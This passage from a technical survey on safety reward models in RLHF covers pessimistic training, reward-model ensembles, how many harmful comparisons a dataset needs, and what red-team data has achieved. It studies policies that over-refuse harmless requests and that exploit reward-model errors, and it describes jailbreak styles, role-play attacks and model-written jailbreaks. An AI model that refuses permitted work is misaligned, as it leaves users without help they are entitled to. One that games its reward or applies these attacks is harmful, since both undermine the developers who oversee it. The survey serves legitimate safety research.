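The same limit applies to good responses. If the reference policy gives an excellent answer once in 1,000 replies and the reward model correctly scores it 5 points above everything else, the method raises that rate to only about 1.5%. Reducing $\beta$ would allow more improvement but also more exploitation of the reward model's errors.

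Huang and colleagues use a four-response problem to argue that this is still a better tradeoff. In a version with 10,000 comparisons, the reference policy gives an ordinary answer (true reward 0.5) half the time. An excellent answer (reward 1) and a bad one (reward 0) each appear on average once in 20,000 replies, and the remaining replies are a fourth answer, also with reward 0. The learner is given that one of the two rare answers has a reward of 1, but not which one. About 14% of the time, neither appears in the data, and the learner may pick the wrong one.

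If it does, DPO with $\beta=0.05$ gives the bad answer in about 69% of replies. The chi-squared method gives it in 0.05% and gives the ordinary answer in nearly all the rest. It matches the good behavior that the data cover, though it doesn't find the excellent answer, which would be impossible with these data. DPO would also do well here with a larger penalty, giving the ordinary answer about 98% of the time at $\beta=0.1$. Huang and colleagues therefore add a more elaborate construction in which no value of $\beta$ makes DPO competitive.

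The number of comparisons their guarantee requires is proportional to the good policy's average density ratio and doesn't depend on any other policy's ratio. However, this ratio is for whole responses, and they say their proof technique can't make use of similarities between responses the way feature-based coefficients do. A change in phrasing alone can make the ratio enormous, so the guarantee may be very weak even when the reward model is accurate.

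### Imitating the covered responses

Another approach adds ordinary imitation to preference training. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) start with a pessimistic game in which the learner looks for the best policy against a reward function that an adversary chooses. The adversary balances fitting the comparisons against giving the policy a low reward. They show that, under certain conditions, this game reduces to the DPO loss plus a supervised loss that trains the policy to imitate a baseline set of responses, such as the chosen responses in the dataset.

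The example again has three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset is a single comparison in which *a* beats *b*. The DPO loss is lowest when *b* has zero probability, but it doesn't determine how to divide the rest between *a* and *c*. A policy that outputs *a* and *c* half the time each therefore minimizes this loss. Adding the supervised loss rewards making *a* likely, so the policy always outputs *a* and avoids *c*, even though the dataset has no label on *c*.

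The imitated responses must be acceptable, as must the baseline in pessimistic comparison learning. Many chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF aren't, because they are only the less harmful of two harmful answers. A developer could imitate refusals instead, which the theory of Liu and colleagues allows if the data cover refusals well.

Huang and colleagues dispute how far this guarantee extends. The existing proofs assume that the set of possible policies is convex, meaning roughly that a mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed, and they argue that real language models don't satisfy this assumption. They prove that without convexity, DPO with a supervised loss can fail even if the data cover a good policy, as in their four-response problem. Liu and colleagues found that the combined loss outperformed DPO on chat benchmarks, so it may well be a useful regularizer in practice. But those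 benchmarks measure general quality and provide little evidence about rare harmful replies.

### When the reward model is confidently wrong

The methods above avoid estimating the uncertainty of individual scores. The usual way to estimate it is with an ensemble of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues optimized either the lowest score in the ensemble or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. In experiments with a gold reward model, these objectives nearly eliminated overoptimization for best-of-$n$ sampling and, when combined with a small KL penalty, for reinforcement learning.

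Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Ensembles also reduced reward hacking in their experiments, but some kinds persisted because all the members made similar mistakes. Members from separate pretraining runs worked better than members that differed only in fine-tuning, perhaps because shared pretraining leads to shared errors. But even separately pretrained models learned from the same preference data. If that data contains no harmful answers written in a confident, detailed style, every member may learn that this style is good.

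Suppose five reward models give a disguised set of bomb-making instructions scores between 4.8 and 5.2, and give a refusal 0. Taking the lowest score changes almost nothing, and the disagreement penalty is tiny. The ensemble's disagreement measures how much the results of training vary, not how wrong they are. FREEHAND would handle this case better in principle, since it considers every reward function that fits the data, including ones that no training run produced.

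Uncertainty can also determine when to get a second opinion. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain* (Xu et al., 2025) sends uncertain comparisons to a slower, stronger language model and uses the reward model for the rest. For the same number of calls to the judge, this was more accurate on reward-model benchmarks than choosing comparisons at random. The judge may also correctly rate an unfamiliar good answer that a pessimistic deduction would teach the policy to avoid. But the five reward models above would all rank the instructions above the refusal, so the comparison would never reach the judge. Sending a random sample of confident comparisons as well would catch some of these errors, though probably not rare ones.

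For harmful behavior, the most informative test would be limited to harmful answers that the reward model scores above a refusal, and would measure how many of them the uncertainty estimate flags. Suppose it flags 90 out of 100. A pessimistic deduction can keep the policy away from those 90, but optimization will still raise the probability of the other ten. A larger deduction won't help much with those ten, because their estimated uncertainty is low. The developer has to find and label them, or use a reward model that makes different mistakes.

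## How many examples of a bad behavior are enough?

An ordinary reward model, trained without pessimism, needs a dataset that contains evidence about the bad responses optimization might reach. The most useful evidence comes from mixed comparisons, which pair a bad response with an acceptable one. A developer can estimate how many mixed comparisons are needed in the worst case from the reward model's average error on the data.

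### A worst-case count

Let $q$ be the share of comparisons that are mixed. The error on a comparison is the difference between the learned and the true reward gap, and $e$ is the average of its square over the whole dataset. Splitting that average into mixed comparisons and the rest gives

$$e = q\,e_{\text{mixed}} + (1-q)\,e_{\text{rest}} \;\ge\; q\,e_{\text{mixed}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_{\text{mixed}} \le \frac{e}{q}.$$

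The two sides are equal if the reward model makes no errors anywhere else. Suppose $e=0.01$, so a typical gap is wrong by only 0.1 points, and the dataset has 100,000 comparisons.

| Share $q$ | Mixed comparisons | Typical error on them, at most | Effect on the odds of a bad response at $\beta=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 3.2 | up to 38,000 times |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1.0 | up to 28 times |
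| 10% | 10,000 | 0.32 | up to 2.9 times |

The last column shows how much the reward error multiplies the odds of a bad response over an acceptable one. For the best policy under a KL penalty, this factor is $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$. With 100 mixed comparisons, a reward model that is accurate to a tenth of a point on average could still make those odds 38,000 times as high as the true rewards would.

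More data reduces $e$. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for linear reward models. Ignoring the factor $\kappa$ for one-sided comparisons, the squared error on the data in this bound shrinks roughly in proportion to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons. The squared error on mixed comparisons is then at most about $d/(nq)$, where $nq$ is the number of mixed comparisons. Adding 900,000 ordinary comparisons to the dataset above would divide both $e$ and $q$ by ten, so the bound would not change.

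Liu and colleagues list feature dimensions $d$ from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3. By this rough formula, a worst-case error of 1 point takes between 768 and 12,288 mixed comparisons, and an error of 0.32 takes ten times as many. Zhu and colleagues expect the features of meaningful text to vary in far fewer than $d$ directions, which would reduce the number of comparisons needed.

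These estimates may also be too high because the worst case assumes that all the error falls on the mixed comparisons. Suppose a bad behavior involves only $k$ features of its own, and the rest of the dataset determines the weights of the others. With $m$ mixed comparisons, the squared error on them is about $\kappa k/m$. For one feature and a true gap of 2 points, about ten mixed comparisons reduce the error to 1 point. So the number needed could be ten or ten thousand, depending mostly on how many features set the behavior apart, which developers rarely know.

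The share matters again if the reward model can't represent the true reward exactly. Its average squared error then has a floor that no amount of data removes. If the floor is 0.001 and mixed comparisons are 0.1% of the data, the error on them can stay as high as 1 point, compared with at most 0.1 points if they are 10% of the data. Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear reward models, a class that includes neural networks, contains a similar term that doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could remove it.

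### Could a better learner need fewer?

In general, no learner can improve on the worst case by more than a constant factor. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches the worst case up to a constant and applies to every learner, including pessimistic ones.

Their construction has $d/3$ prompts with no features in common, and three responses to each. Response 3 always has a reward of 0. Most comparisons are between responses 2 and 3, so the learner can estimate the reward of response 2 well. Only a share $q$ are between responses 1 and 3. Response 1 is either better or worse than response 2 by a small amount $\Delta$, independently for each prompt, and the learner can only tell which from these rare comparisons.

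Each prompt gets $3nq/d$ of those rare comparisons. The evidence they provide grows with their number times $\Delta^2$, so if $\Delta$ is around $\sqrt{d/(nq)}$, the two possibilities remain hard to tell apart, and any learner will sometimes choose wrongly. The worst-case loss is therefore at least

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{nq}}$$

for some constant $c$, provided that $q$ is at most one half and the dataset is large enough. (Zhu and colleagues state the result with a coverage coefficient $\Lambda$, where $q=2/\Lambda^2$.) For a sense of scale, telling a response that wins 50% of its comparisons from one that wins 55%, with 95% reliability either way, takes about 1,100 comparisons. If only 1% of the comparisons are of the useful kind, the developer has to collect 110,000 for that prompt.

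The theorem limits how well anyone can tell, from comparisons alone, whether a rarely compared response is good or bad. It doesn't establish that avoiding bad behavior takes many examples. If response 1 is the rarely compared one, a learner that always gives response 2 never gives a bad response 1. It also misses the cases where response 1 is the best, and the possibility of those cases creates the loss in the theorem. An ordinary reward model has to judge whether the rare response is good or bad, because it scores that response either higher or lower than the alternative.

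### Many kinds of bad behavior

The prompts in this construction share no features, so evidence about one gives no information about the others. Likewise, if one kind of bad behavior needs $m$ mixed comparisons, $K$ unrelated kinds need about $Km$.

The real increase is a little larger, because a policy can exploit whichever kind the reward model gets wrong. In the earlier example where a recipe was 1 point worse than a refusal, 11 mixed comparisons left about a 5% chance that the recipe would win most of them. With 100 unrelated kinds and 11 comparisons of each, the reward model has about a 99% chance of getting at least one kind wrong. Getting that chance below 5% takes 45 comparisons of each, or 4,500 in total.

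A dataset needs fewer examples when bad behaviors share features. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, describes annotators writing dangerous prompts along two dimensions: the topic of the risk and the style of the attack, such as role play, false premises or a language other than English. With 20 topics and 50 styles, there would be 1,000 combinations. If each combination's penalty were a topic part plus a style part, 69 numbers would determine all the penalties, and the developer could leave most combinations out of the data. But some harms will depend on the combination. For example, a role-played insult may be harmless when a role-played synthesis route isn't, in which case the data has to include that pairing of topic and style.

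The best evidence so far on how much real reward models share features across kinds of harm comes from corrupting one. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) fine-tuned a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single domain, and the model's preferences reversed in seven other domains. The fine-tuning moved the model's representation of harmful responses as a whole to the side that earns a positive score. These results are hard to explain if each domain has its own features. But 1,000 correct labels in one domain might not protect the other seven, since corrupting a shared feature may be easier than building a reliable one.

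Direct evidence on protection comes from trained policies. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained three language models with DPO on comparisons about cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity, using 787 to 1,500 pairs per domain. Training in one domain also reduced harmful replies elsewhere, most clearly on a general safety test. So there are probably far fewer unrelated kinds of bad behavior than categories in a typical safety policy.

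### Finding the examples

Even a few dozen examples can be out of reach if the developer waits for them to turn up. If a behavior has probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $N$ independent responses is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$N \approx \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

It takes about 3,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that appears once in 1,000 responses, and about three million for one that appears once in a million. Collecting 1,000 examples of the one-in-a-million behavior would take about a billion responses.

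A classifier could screen a billion responses so that people wouldn't have to read them all. But if it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless responses, it would produce a million false alarms alongside at most 1,000 real cases. It would also be of little use for finding subtle faults, such as an omitted caveat.

Behavior this rare can still matter. As shown earlier, if the reward model overrates a one-in-a-billion response by a few points, optimization can make that response common. Seeing such a response once takes about three billion samples.

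This is the reason to sample bad behavior deliberately. If jailbreak prompts or a less restrained model (the next section covers the methods) raise the rate to one in ten, 30 responses are enough to see the behavior once, and 10,000 will contain about 1,000 examples. Under the Bradley–Terry model, deliberate sampling doesn't bias the reward estimates, because each label depends only on the two responses being compared, not on how the developer obtained them.

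### Experiments on the dose

In the most relevant experiments, researchers vary the number of harmful comparisons and measure the result. Few have done this with reward models, so most of the evidence comes from training policies directly.

*Llama 2* reports the best-known early experiment. Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and fine-tuned a pretrained model with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose substantially and the lowest-scoring replies gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. On one prompt, which asked for insulting jokes for a comedy roast, the safety score was 0.05 with about 1,000 safety examples, 0.18 with 10,000, 0.91 with 25,000, and between 0.93 and 0.94 with 50,000 or more. By then the model was refusing to write the jokes, and its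 helpfulness score on this prompt had fallen from 0.65 to 0.38. False refusals also became more common with more safety data, but they stayed rare on ordinary helpfulness prompts, at about 0.05%.

This experiment varied the policy's training data but not the reward models. Meta also graded the replies with its own safety reward model, so kinds of harm that model hadn't learned to recognize wouldn't have lowered the scores.

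The same report has some less direct evidence about reward models. Only 18% of Meta's safety comparisons set a safe response against an unsafe one; in 47% both responses were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta trained one reward model mainly on safety data and another mainly on helpfulness data, with some safety comparisons mixed in. On safety comparisons that labelers found clear-cut, the safety model was right 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%. On clear-cut helpfulness comparisons, the safety model was right 64.6% of the time and the helpfulness model 80.7%. Obvious safety judgments seem to need less specialized data than helpfulness judgments do. Accuracy was still rising when Meta had used all of its more than one million comparisons, but Meta increased every kind of data together, so the result can't isolate the effect of harmful examples.

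Guan and colleagues tested more directly whether the number of examples or their share of the dataset matters more. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on up to 63,094 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, and separately on a filtered subset of 5,406 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe response. They measured how often the model complied with harmful requests that included instructions not to refuse. Before training, it complied 34.9% of the time.

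If the filtered pairs are spread evenly through the full dataset, they make up about 8.6% of any random sample from it, so the two series can be matched by the number of safe–unsafe pairs.

| Filtered pairs used alone | Harmful compliance | Sample of the full dataset | Filtered pairs it would contain | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.8% | 5,000 | 430 | 25.0% |
| 1,000 | 24.0% | 10,000 | 860 | 19.8% |
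| 2,000 | 12.8% | 20,000 | 1,700 | 16.3% |
| 5,406 | 0.3% | 63,094 | 5,406 | 9.9% |

In the first two rows, the number of safe–unsafe pairs predicts the results fairly well. Adding more than ten times as many other comparisons helped only slightly, even though the larger samples also meant more training steps. In the last row, the share of safe–unsafe pairs clearly matters. The full dataset contains all 5,406 filtered pairs, yet the model trained on it complied with harmful requests about 30 times as often as the model trained on those pairs alone. Many of the other comparisons rank one unsafe answer above another, so DPO may have reinforced some of the behavior that the filtered pairs discouraged.

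In both series, adding pairs was still improving results at the largest sizes tested. Training on 100 or 200 pairs had almost no effect, and the largest improvement in the filtered series came from the last increase, from 2,000 to 5,406 pairs. In samples of the full dataset, an eightfold increase from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs roughly halved harmful compliance, from 25.0% to 12.2%. Each result above 200 pairs comes from a single training run.

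The model that scored 0.3% also refused 69% of harmless questions worded to sound dangerous, up from 48% before training, so part of the improvement may be indiscriminate refusal. But in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, false refusals fell slightly after training with either dataset. Its harmful compliance dropped to zero with the filtered pairs, compared with 12.5% with the full dataset.

Imitation training provides more evidence that the share of safety examples can matter even when their number is fixed. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) kept 4,000 examples of safe answers to harmful requests and increased the general-purpose examples from 4,000 to 20,000, which reduced the safety gains. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, kept 1,539 refusals and raised general data from 10% to 60% of the mix. The model handled all 16 test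 items safely with up to 30% general data and failed one or two at higher percentages, too few to establish a decline.

More safety data isn't always better. In *GR-SAP* (2026), mixing 10% safety data into fine-tuning on math problems cut OLMo 2's rate of harmful replies from 2.94% to 1.67%, but raising the share beyond 10%, toward 30%, increased Llama 3's rate from 0.86% to 8.07%. *DataRx* (2026) reports similar reversals and suggests that the model may have overfitted because the added examples covered too few kinds of risk. However, this kind of imitation data contains good answers and no rejected responses, so these results are weak evidence of how many bad responses a reward model needs.

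The closest thing to a dose experiment on reward models changed labels instead of adding examples. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into separate, often interpretable features, to find the comparisons in which safety-related features most favored the chosen response. They then reversed the labels on those comparisons, retrained the reward models, and tested them on the safety part of RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher.

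| Labels reversed | 1B, selected | 1B, random | 3B, selected | 3B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 92.3% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 0.5% (about 510) | 83.1% | 93.2% | 86.9% | 94.7% |
| 5% (about 5,100) | 71.8% | 92.8% | 75.1% | 93.9% |

Reversing about 510 well-chosen labels did far more damage than reversing 5,100 at random. Removing a random 10% of the comparisons also made little difference, lowering accuracy by about one point at both sizes. Most of the dataset was therefore redundant for this test, while a few hundred comparisons had a disproportionate effect on the result. Reversing a label does more harm than deleting it, because it adds false evidence as well as removing true evidence. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how well a reward model would do without those 510 comparisons.

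*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* varied which responses a reward model learned from, and found that safety accuracy fell when fewer of the comparisons set harmful responses against acceptable ones. Like Shi and colleagues' study, it measured accuracy on a fixed test set. Neither study trained a policy against its reward models, so neither shows how many comparisons between harmful and acceptable responses would have kept the scores reliable under optimization.

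## What has red-team data done for reward models?

Ordinary sampling rarely produces the harmful answers that a reward model needs in its training data, so developers have people or other models attack the language model and save the results. Since 2022, several developers have trained reward models on such red-team data and used them to train policies. They rarely varied the amount of harmful data, but they measured how the final policies behaved.

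### Anthropic's attackers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models by 324 US crowdworkers. At each turn, the worker saw two replies, picked the more harmful one and continued the conversation from there. This gave workers two chances per turn to get a harmful reply, and each choice also labeled which reply in the pair was more harmful. The workers decided for themselves what counted as harmful.

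In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on comparisons of this kind. Their first batch had 42,000 red-team comparisons and 44,000 about helpfulness. The replies came from an early model whose only safeguard came from example conversations with a well-behaved assistant. Later batches, from better models, added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 red-team ones. Almost all the red-team comparisons therefore came from the earliest model, and none came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

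One experiment held the total at 42,000 comparisons and varied the red-team share from 0% to 100%. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did significantly worse than chance on the red-team test, so it usually preferred the more harmful reply, probably because the most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is also the most harmful. Training only on red-team data caused the opposite failure. In larger models, average accuracy rose steeply as the mixture moved away from either extreme and was fairly flat in between, which suggests that a few thousand comparisons of the missing kind produced most of the improvement.

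The same conflict appeared when Meta used reactions from its chatbot's users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones users would mark with a heart. The model sometimes penalized justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them. Filtering the data with a small safety classifier barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward model, trained on expert comparisons of replies to adversarial prompts. Safety scores still fell when they added the heart reward to the training objective. Good coverage of bad behavior in one reward model doesn't protect a policy if another part of its objective favors that behavior.

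Ganguli and colleagues tested the effect of red-team data on finished models of up to 52 billion parameters. Among policies trained by reinforcement learning, larger ones were harder to attack according to the harmlessness score, while the other kinds of model showed no such trend. But the score came from the reward model used to train these policies, and the attackers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size. Those ratings are noisy too, since agreement was only poor to fair when three reviewers rated a sample of the attacks.

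The system that was hardest to break, by the attackers' ratings, generated 16 replies and showed the attacker the two that the reward model scored as least harmful. It used no reinforcement learning. Its replies were often harmless only because they were evasive, and every system still produced some harmful replies.

### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind gave its attackers narrower targets. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) sets 23 rules for a dialogue agent called Sparrow, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. Each attacker tried to make the agent break one rule, then recorded whether it had. The researchers used 14,576 of these dialogues to train a reward model that estimates the probability that a dialogue breaks a given rule. They trained a separate reward model to judge general quality, using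 about 73,000 comparisons, and then trained Sparrow with both reward models.

Attackers got Sparrow to break the targeted rule in 8% of conversations, a lower rate than for the baseline models. Training on the preference reward alone increased violations. Adding the rule reward reduced them, as did including attacks among the reinforcement learning prompts, and doing both gave the lowest rate. Attacks are therefore useful both as data for the reward model and as prompts for training the policy.

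In a comparison of about 1,100 dialogues, people told to attack a specific rule were more likely to get the model to break it than people told to elicit any kind of harm. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which few attackers thought of unprompted. But at least 19 of 566 dialogues under the general instruction revealed harms that none of the specific rules covered.

Giving the reward model the rule's text reduced the data it needed. A model given the rule had an 85% chance of ranking a random violation above a random acceptable dialogue, compared with 77% for a general safety classifier, when each was trained on roughly 380 dialogues. With half the data, the figures were 81% and 69%. The model given the rule did better with about 190 dialogues than the general classifier did with 380, presumably because it had already learned from pretraining much of what words like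 "threatening" mean.

Data was very uneven across rules:

| Rule | Ratings | Violation rate | Violations (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claims to feelings or opinions | 4,302 | 41% | 1,760 |
| No medical advice | 1,168 | 19% | 220 |
| No stereotypes | 546 | 14% | 76 |
| No threats | 517 | 9% | 47 |
| No sexual aggression | 284 | 13% | 37 |

Training didn't help with the rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect that having too little data was partly responsible. That can't be the whole explanation, because medical advice had far more recorded violations than threats, and they don't list threats among the failures. They also point out that Sparrow could often find web pages supporting medical claims or even stereotypes, and that many of the people who compared its answers for quality had never worked with the rules. The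 preference reward may therefore have favored some of the answers that the rule reward penalized.

### Labeling responses one at a time

Sparrow's rule labels apply to single dialogues and Anthropic's labels to pairs, and *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses both kinds. Crowdworkers labeled three to six sampled responses to each prompt as safe or unsafe, marking a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a prompt asked for bomb-making instructions, a working procedure could rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness.

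The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model $C$, whose score is higher for more harmful responses. If $y_h$ is the more harmful response in a pair and $y_s$ the less harmful one, the pair's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_h)-C(y_s)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(y_h)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_s\,C(y_s)\big),$$

where $s_h$ and $s_s$ are +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two treat each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary response that has a cost of 0 and lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

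That imaginary response connects the disconnected graph described earlier, in which labelers had compared refusal A with refusal B and procedure C with procedure D. Marking A safe and C unsafe links each pair to the imaginary response, so the cost model can learn that procedures are worse than refusals even though no labeler compared the two directly.

The boundary also works like a response of intermediate quality. Suppose the true gap between a refusal and a procedure is 10 points, with the boundary halfway between them. Estimating that gap with a standard error of 1 takes about 22,000 direct comparisons, by the earlier calculation. If safety labels follow the same sigmoid curve, about 300 labels on each response give the same precision, because each response is only 5 points from the boundary.

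A reward model trained on single labels can learn to classify the prompt rather than the response. Comparisons avoid this because both responses share a prompt, so anything that depends only on the prompt cancels out. Suppose a dataset with single labels contains only working procedures for dangerous requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. A model could fit these labels perfectly by recognizing dangerous requests, but it would then mark a refusal to explain bomb-making as unsafe. The data need both safe and unsafe responses to the same kinds of request, although the responses don't have to be paired.

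Safety labels also don't capture differences within each class. Vague and complete instructions for causing harm are both labeled unsafe, and curt and thoughtful refusals are both labeled safe. Refusing to explain how to bake bread is also labeled safe, so another reward has to penalize that refusal.

Dai and colleagues found that the rankings did help. Training improved harmlessness much less when they replaced the cost model with the output of a plain safety classifier, and also when they asked workers for one overall preference. Workers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 66.53% on safety and 69.00% on helpfulness when they judged these separately.

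Crowdworkers marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the test prompts as harmful. After three rounds of data collection and training, that share fell to 2.45%. The model also became more helpful, and its Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, implies that people would prefer its answers to the original model's about 89% of the time. A model that already refuses most of the test prompts has less to gain.

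The same project produced PKU-SafeRLHF, in which few comparisons pair a safe response with an unsafe one. In the rest, both responses are safe or both are unsafe, but the dataset's safety labels can link these comparisons across the boundary between safe and unsafe. A developer who uses only the rankings, as in the earlier DPO experiments, loses the information in those labels.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes a safety reward model trained only on responses individually labeled safe or unsafe. The developers collected 106,000 prompts for this dataset. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, they avoided learned reward models during the earlier, large-scale reasoning training because of the risk of reward hacking, and added helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last stage.

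The result was unimpressive for so much data. *DeepSeek-R1* rates the model's safety as moderate, about equal to GPT-4o's from May 2024, and higher only with a separate risk-control system. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study by outside researchers, found that the model answered a substantial portion of unsafe prompts harmfully. It also found some evidence that the model was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model with the same base. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the safety reward model, because training for reasoning may have weakened the model's refusals, or the last stage of training may have been too short to restore them.

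### When refusing is the easiest way to score well

Early in their project, Bai and colleagues encountered over-refusal, with many of their policies giving the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers report no rate, but say the problem greatly limited the models' usefulness.

They blame how they collected the data. Workers always continued from the more harmful reply, so conversations became more harmful as they went on, and after the first turn the dataset contained few good responses to harmful requests. The comparisons taught the reward model what to avoid, but not that a reply which explains the problem and tries to change the user's mind is better than "I can't answer that." A flat refusal was enough for a very high score. During training, the policy's harmlessness score rose into the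 upper tail of the scores in the data, where the reward model had few examples, while its helpfulness score stayed within the usual range.

A side experiment in the same paper helps explain why refusal is so easy to learn. It tried to detect red-team requests by measuring how far a model's internal activity on a request was from its activity on ordinary requests. With no harmful examples, the best detector had about an 85% chance of ranking a random red-team request as more unusual than a random ordinary one. Ten harmful examples raised this to 94%. A policy can therefore learn to recognize dangerous topics from very little data, but learning which answers on those topics are acceptable takes much more.

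Using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem. Bai and colleagues would have preferred that workers choose the best reply instead of the worst, but in early trials workers made mistakes when they had to provoke harmful replies while choosing harmless ones.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* addresses over-refusal through its preference data. Its harmful prompts come from four public collections, two focused on dangerous content and two on jailbreak techniques, and the developers balanced them with harmless prompts. The labels rank safe answers above unsafe ones on the harmful prompts and above needless refusals on the harmless ones. Some safe answers do more than refuse, because the developers' templates for self-harm prompts encourage the model to mention suicide prevention helplines.

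The labels in these pairs follow from how the developers generated the responses, and a classifier checks that each response is of the intended kind. The data are cheap because no person compares the two responses, but the needless refusals come from templates, so a reward model might learn to penalize the templates' wording instead of needless refusal in general. If the harmless prompts are all about subjects like baking bread, a reward model can also fit the data by favoring refusals whenever a topic sounds dangerous, so the data also need harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Without them, over-refusal can get worse. In the dose experiments described earlier, training on safe–unsafe pairs alone made a small Qwen model refuse many more such questions, although a larger Llama model refused slightly fewer.

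Dai and colleagues addressed the problem during policy training. Their method maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. The weight on cost rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't, so a policy that is already safe enough gains little from further refusals. They also tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. At the lowest and highest weights, the policy sacrificed one goal for the other, and even moderate weights did worse than the adjustable one. However, a policy can meet a limit on average cost and still produce harmful responses on rare occasions. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 9, the average is 0.

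### What attackers miss

The number of attacks in a dataset can overstate how many kinds of bad behavior it covers. About 50 of Anthropic's 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers generated many of theirs by filling in a single template that asked for insults. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks asking for malicious code, even though the models had learned some Python. Their staff discovered that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked well, but the released dataset has no examples of that. Some workers asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, but may not have known enough chemistry to tell whether the answers would work.

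Reward models can partly make up for such gaps by generalizing. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on conversations that another research group had collected with different chatbots, and it gave significantly lower scores to the replies that group had marked harmful. But it failed badly on a subtler fault when given a question about US presidential elections, strongly preferring a fluent explanation with errors to an honest admission of ignorance. People had written both answers for the test, and the reward model had trained only on text from language models.

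Some harms show up only across many conversations. After reinforcement learning, Sparrow answered "I don't know" less often when asked ambiguous questions about people from different social groups. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 87% to 65%, and its wrong answers tended to follow stereotypes. A labeler checking one dialogue against one rule would have had trouble noticing the pattern.

Attack prompts also become less useful as models improve. After the first round of *Safe RLHF*, the model responded safely to most of the safety prompts from public datasets, so they would seldom have produced new harmful examples. From the second round on, the researchers attacked the current model themselves and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. Each round's cost model had its own test data, and its accuracy at telling safe from unsafe responses was 95.62% in the first round, 84.54% in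 the second and 85.88% in the third. One plausible reason for the drop after the first round is that the improved model's failures were less blatant.

Attackers also improve. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that DeepSeek-R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on safety-trained models from Google and Meta. Developers can use models to write attacks too. Glaese and colleagues had a language model write extra adversarial questions for Sparrow's training because human attacks were expensive to collect. New attacks are easy to generate this way, but someone still has to judge the responses or trust a classifier to do it.

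### The cost to the people involved

Anthropic paid most of its attackers between \$7.50 and \$9.50 for a set of five conversations. At that rate, all 38,961 attacks would have cost roughly \$60,000 to \$75,000, not counting reviewers and staff. The workers who later reviewed the transcripts generally reported few negative emotions in an optional survey, and some said informally that the task was fun.

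DeepMind asked workers whether the harmful language affected them more than similar tasks without it. They said it did in 12 of 533 surveys (2.3%) about attacking the model and 13 of 209 surveys (6.2%) about rating other people's dialogues. Attackers could choose what to write about, but raters had to start reading a dialogue before they could decide to skip it. Both figures are far below the 62.3% of raters who reported a greater negative impact in an earlier study of toxic language. Glaese and colleagues think that mixing harmful and harmless rules and letting people skip tasks may have helped, but they didn't test this.

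They also limited the number of examples collected for the most sensitive rules, and raised the limits only if workers reported no harm to their well-being. This protected the workers but left fewer examples of some of the worst behavior for training the reward model, with only about 37 violations of the rule against sexual aggression.

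## Which bad responses teach a reward model most?

Two datasets with the same number of bad responses can produce very different reward models, depending largely on which bad responses the developer picks and what those responses are compared with.

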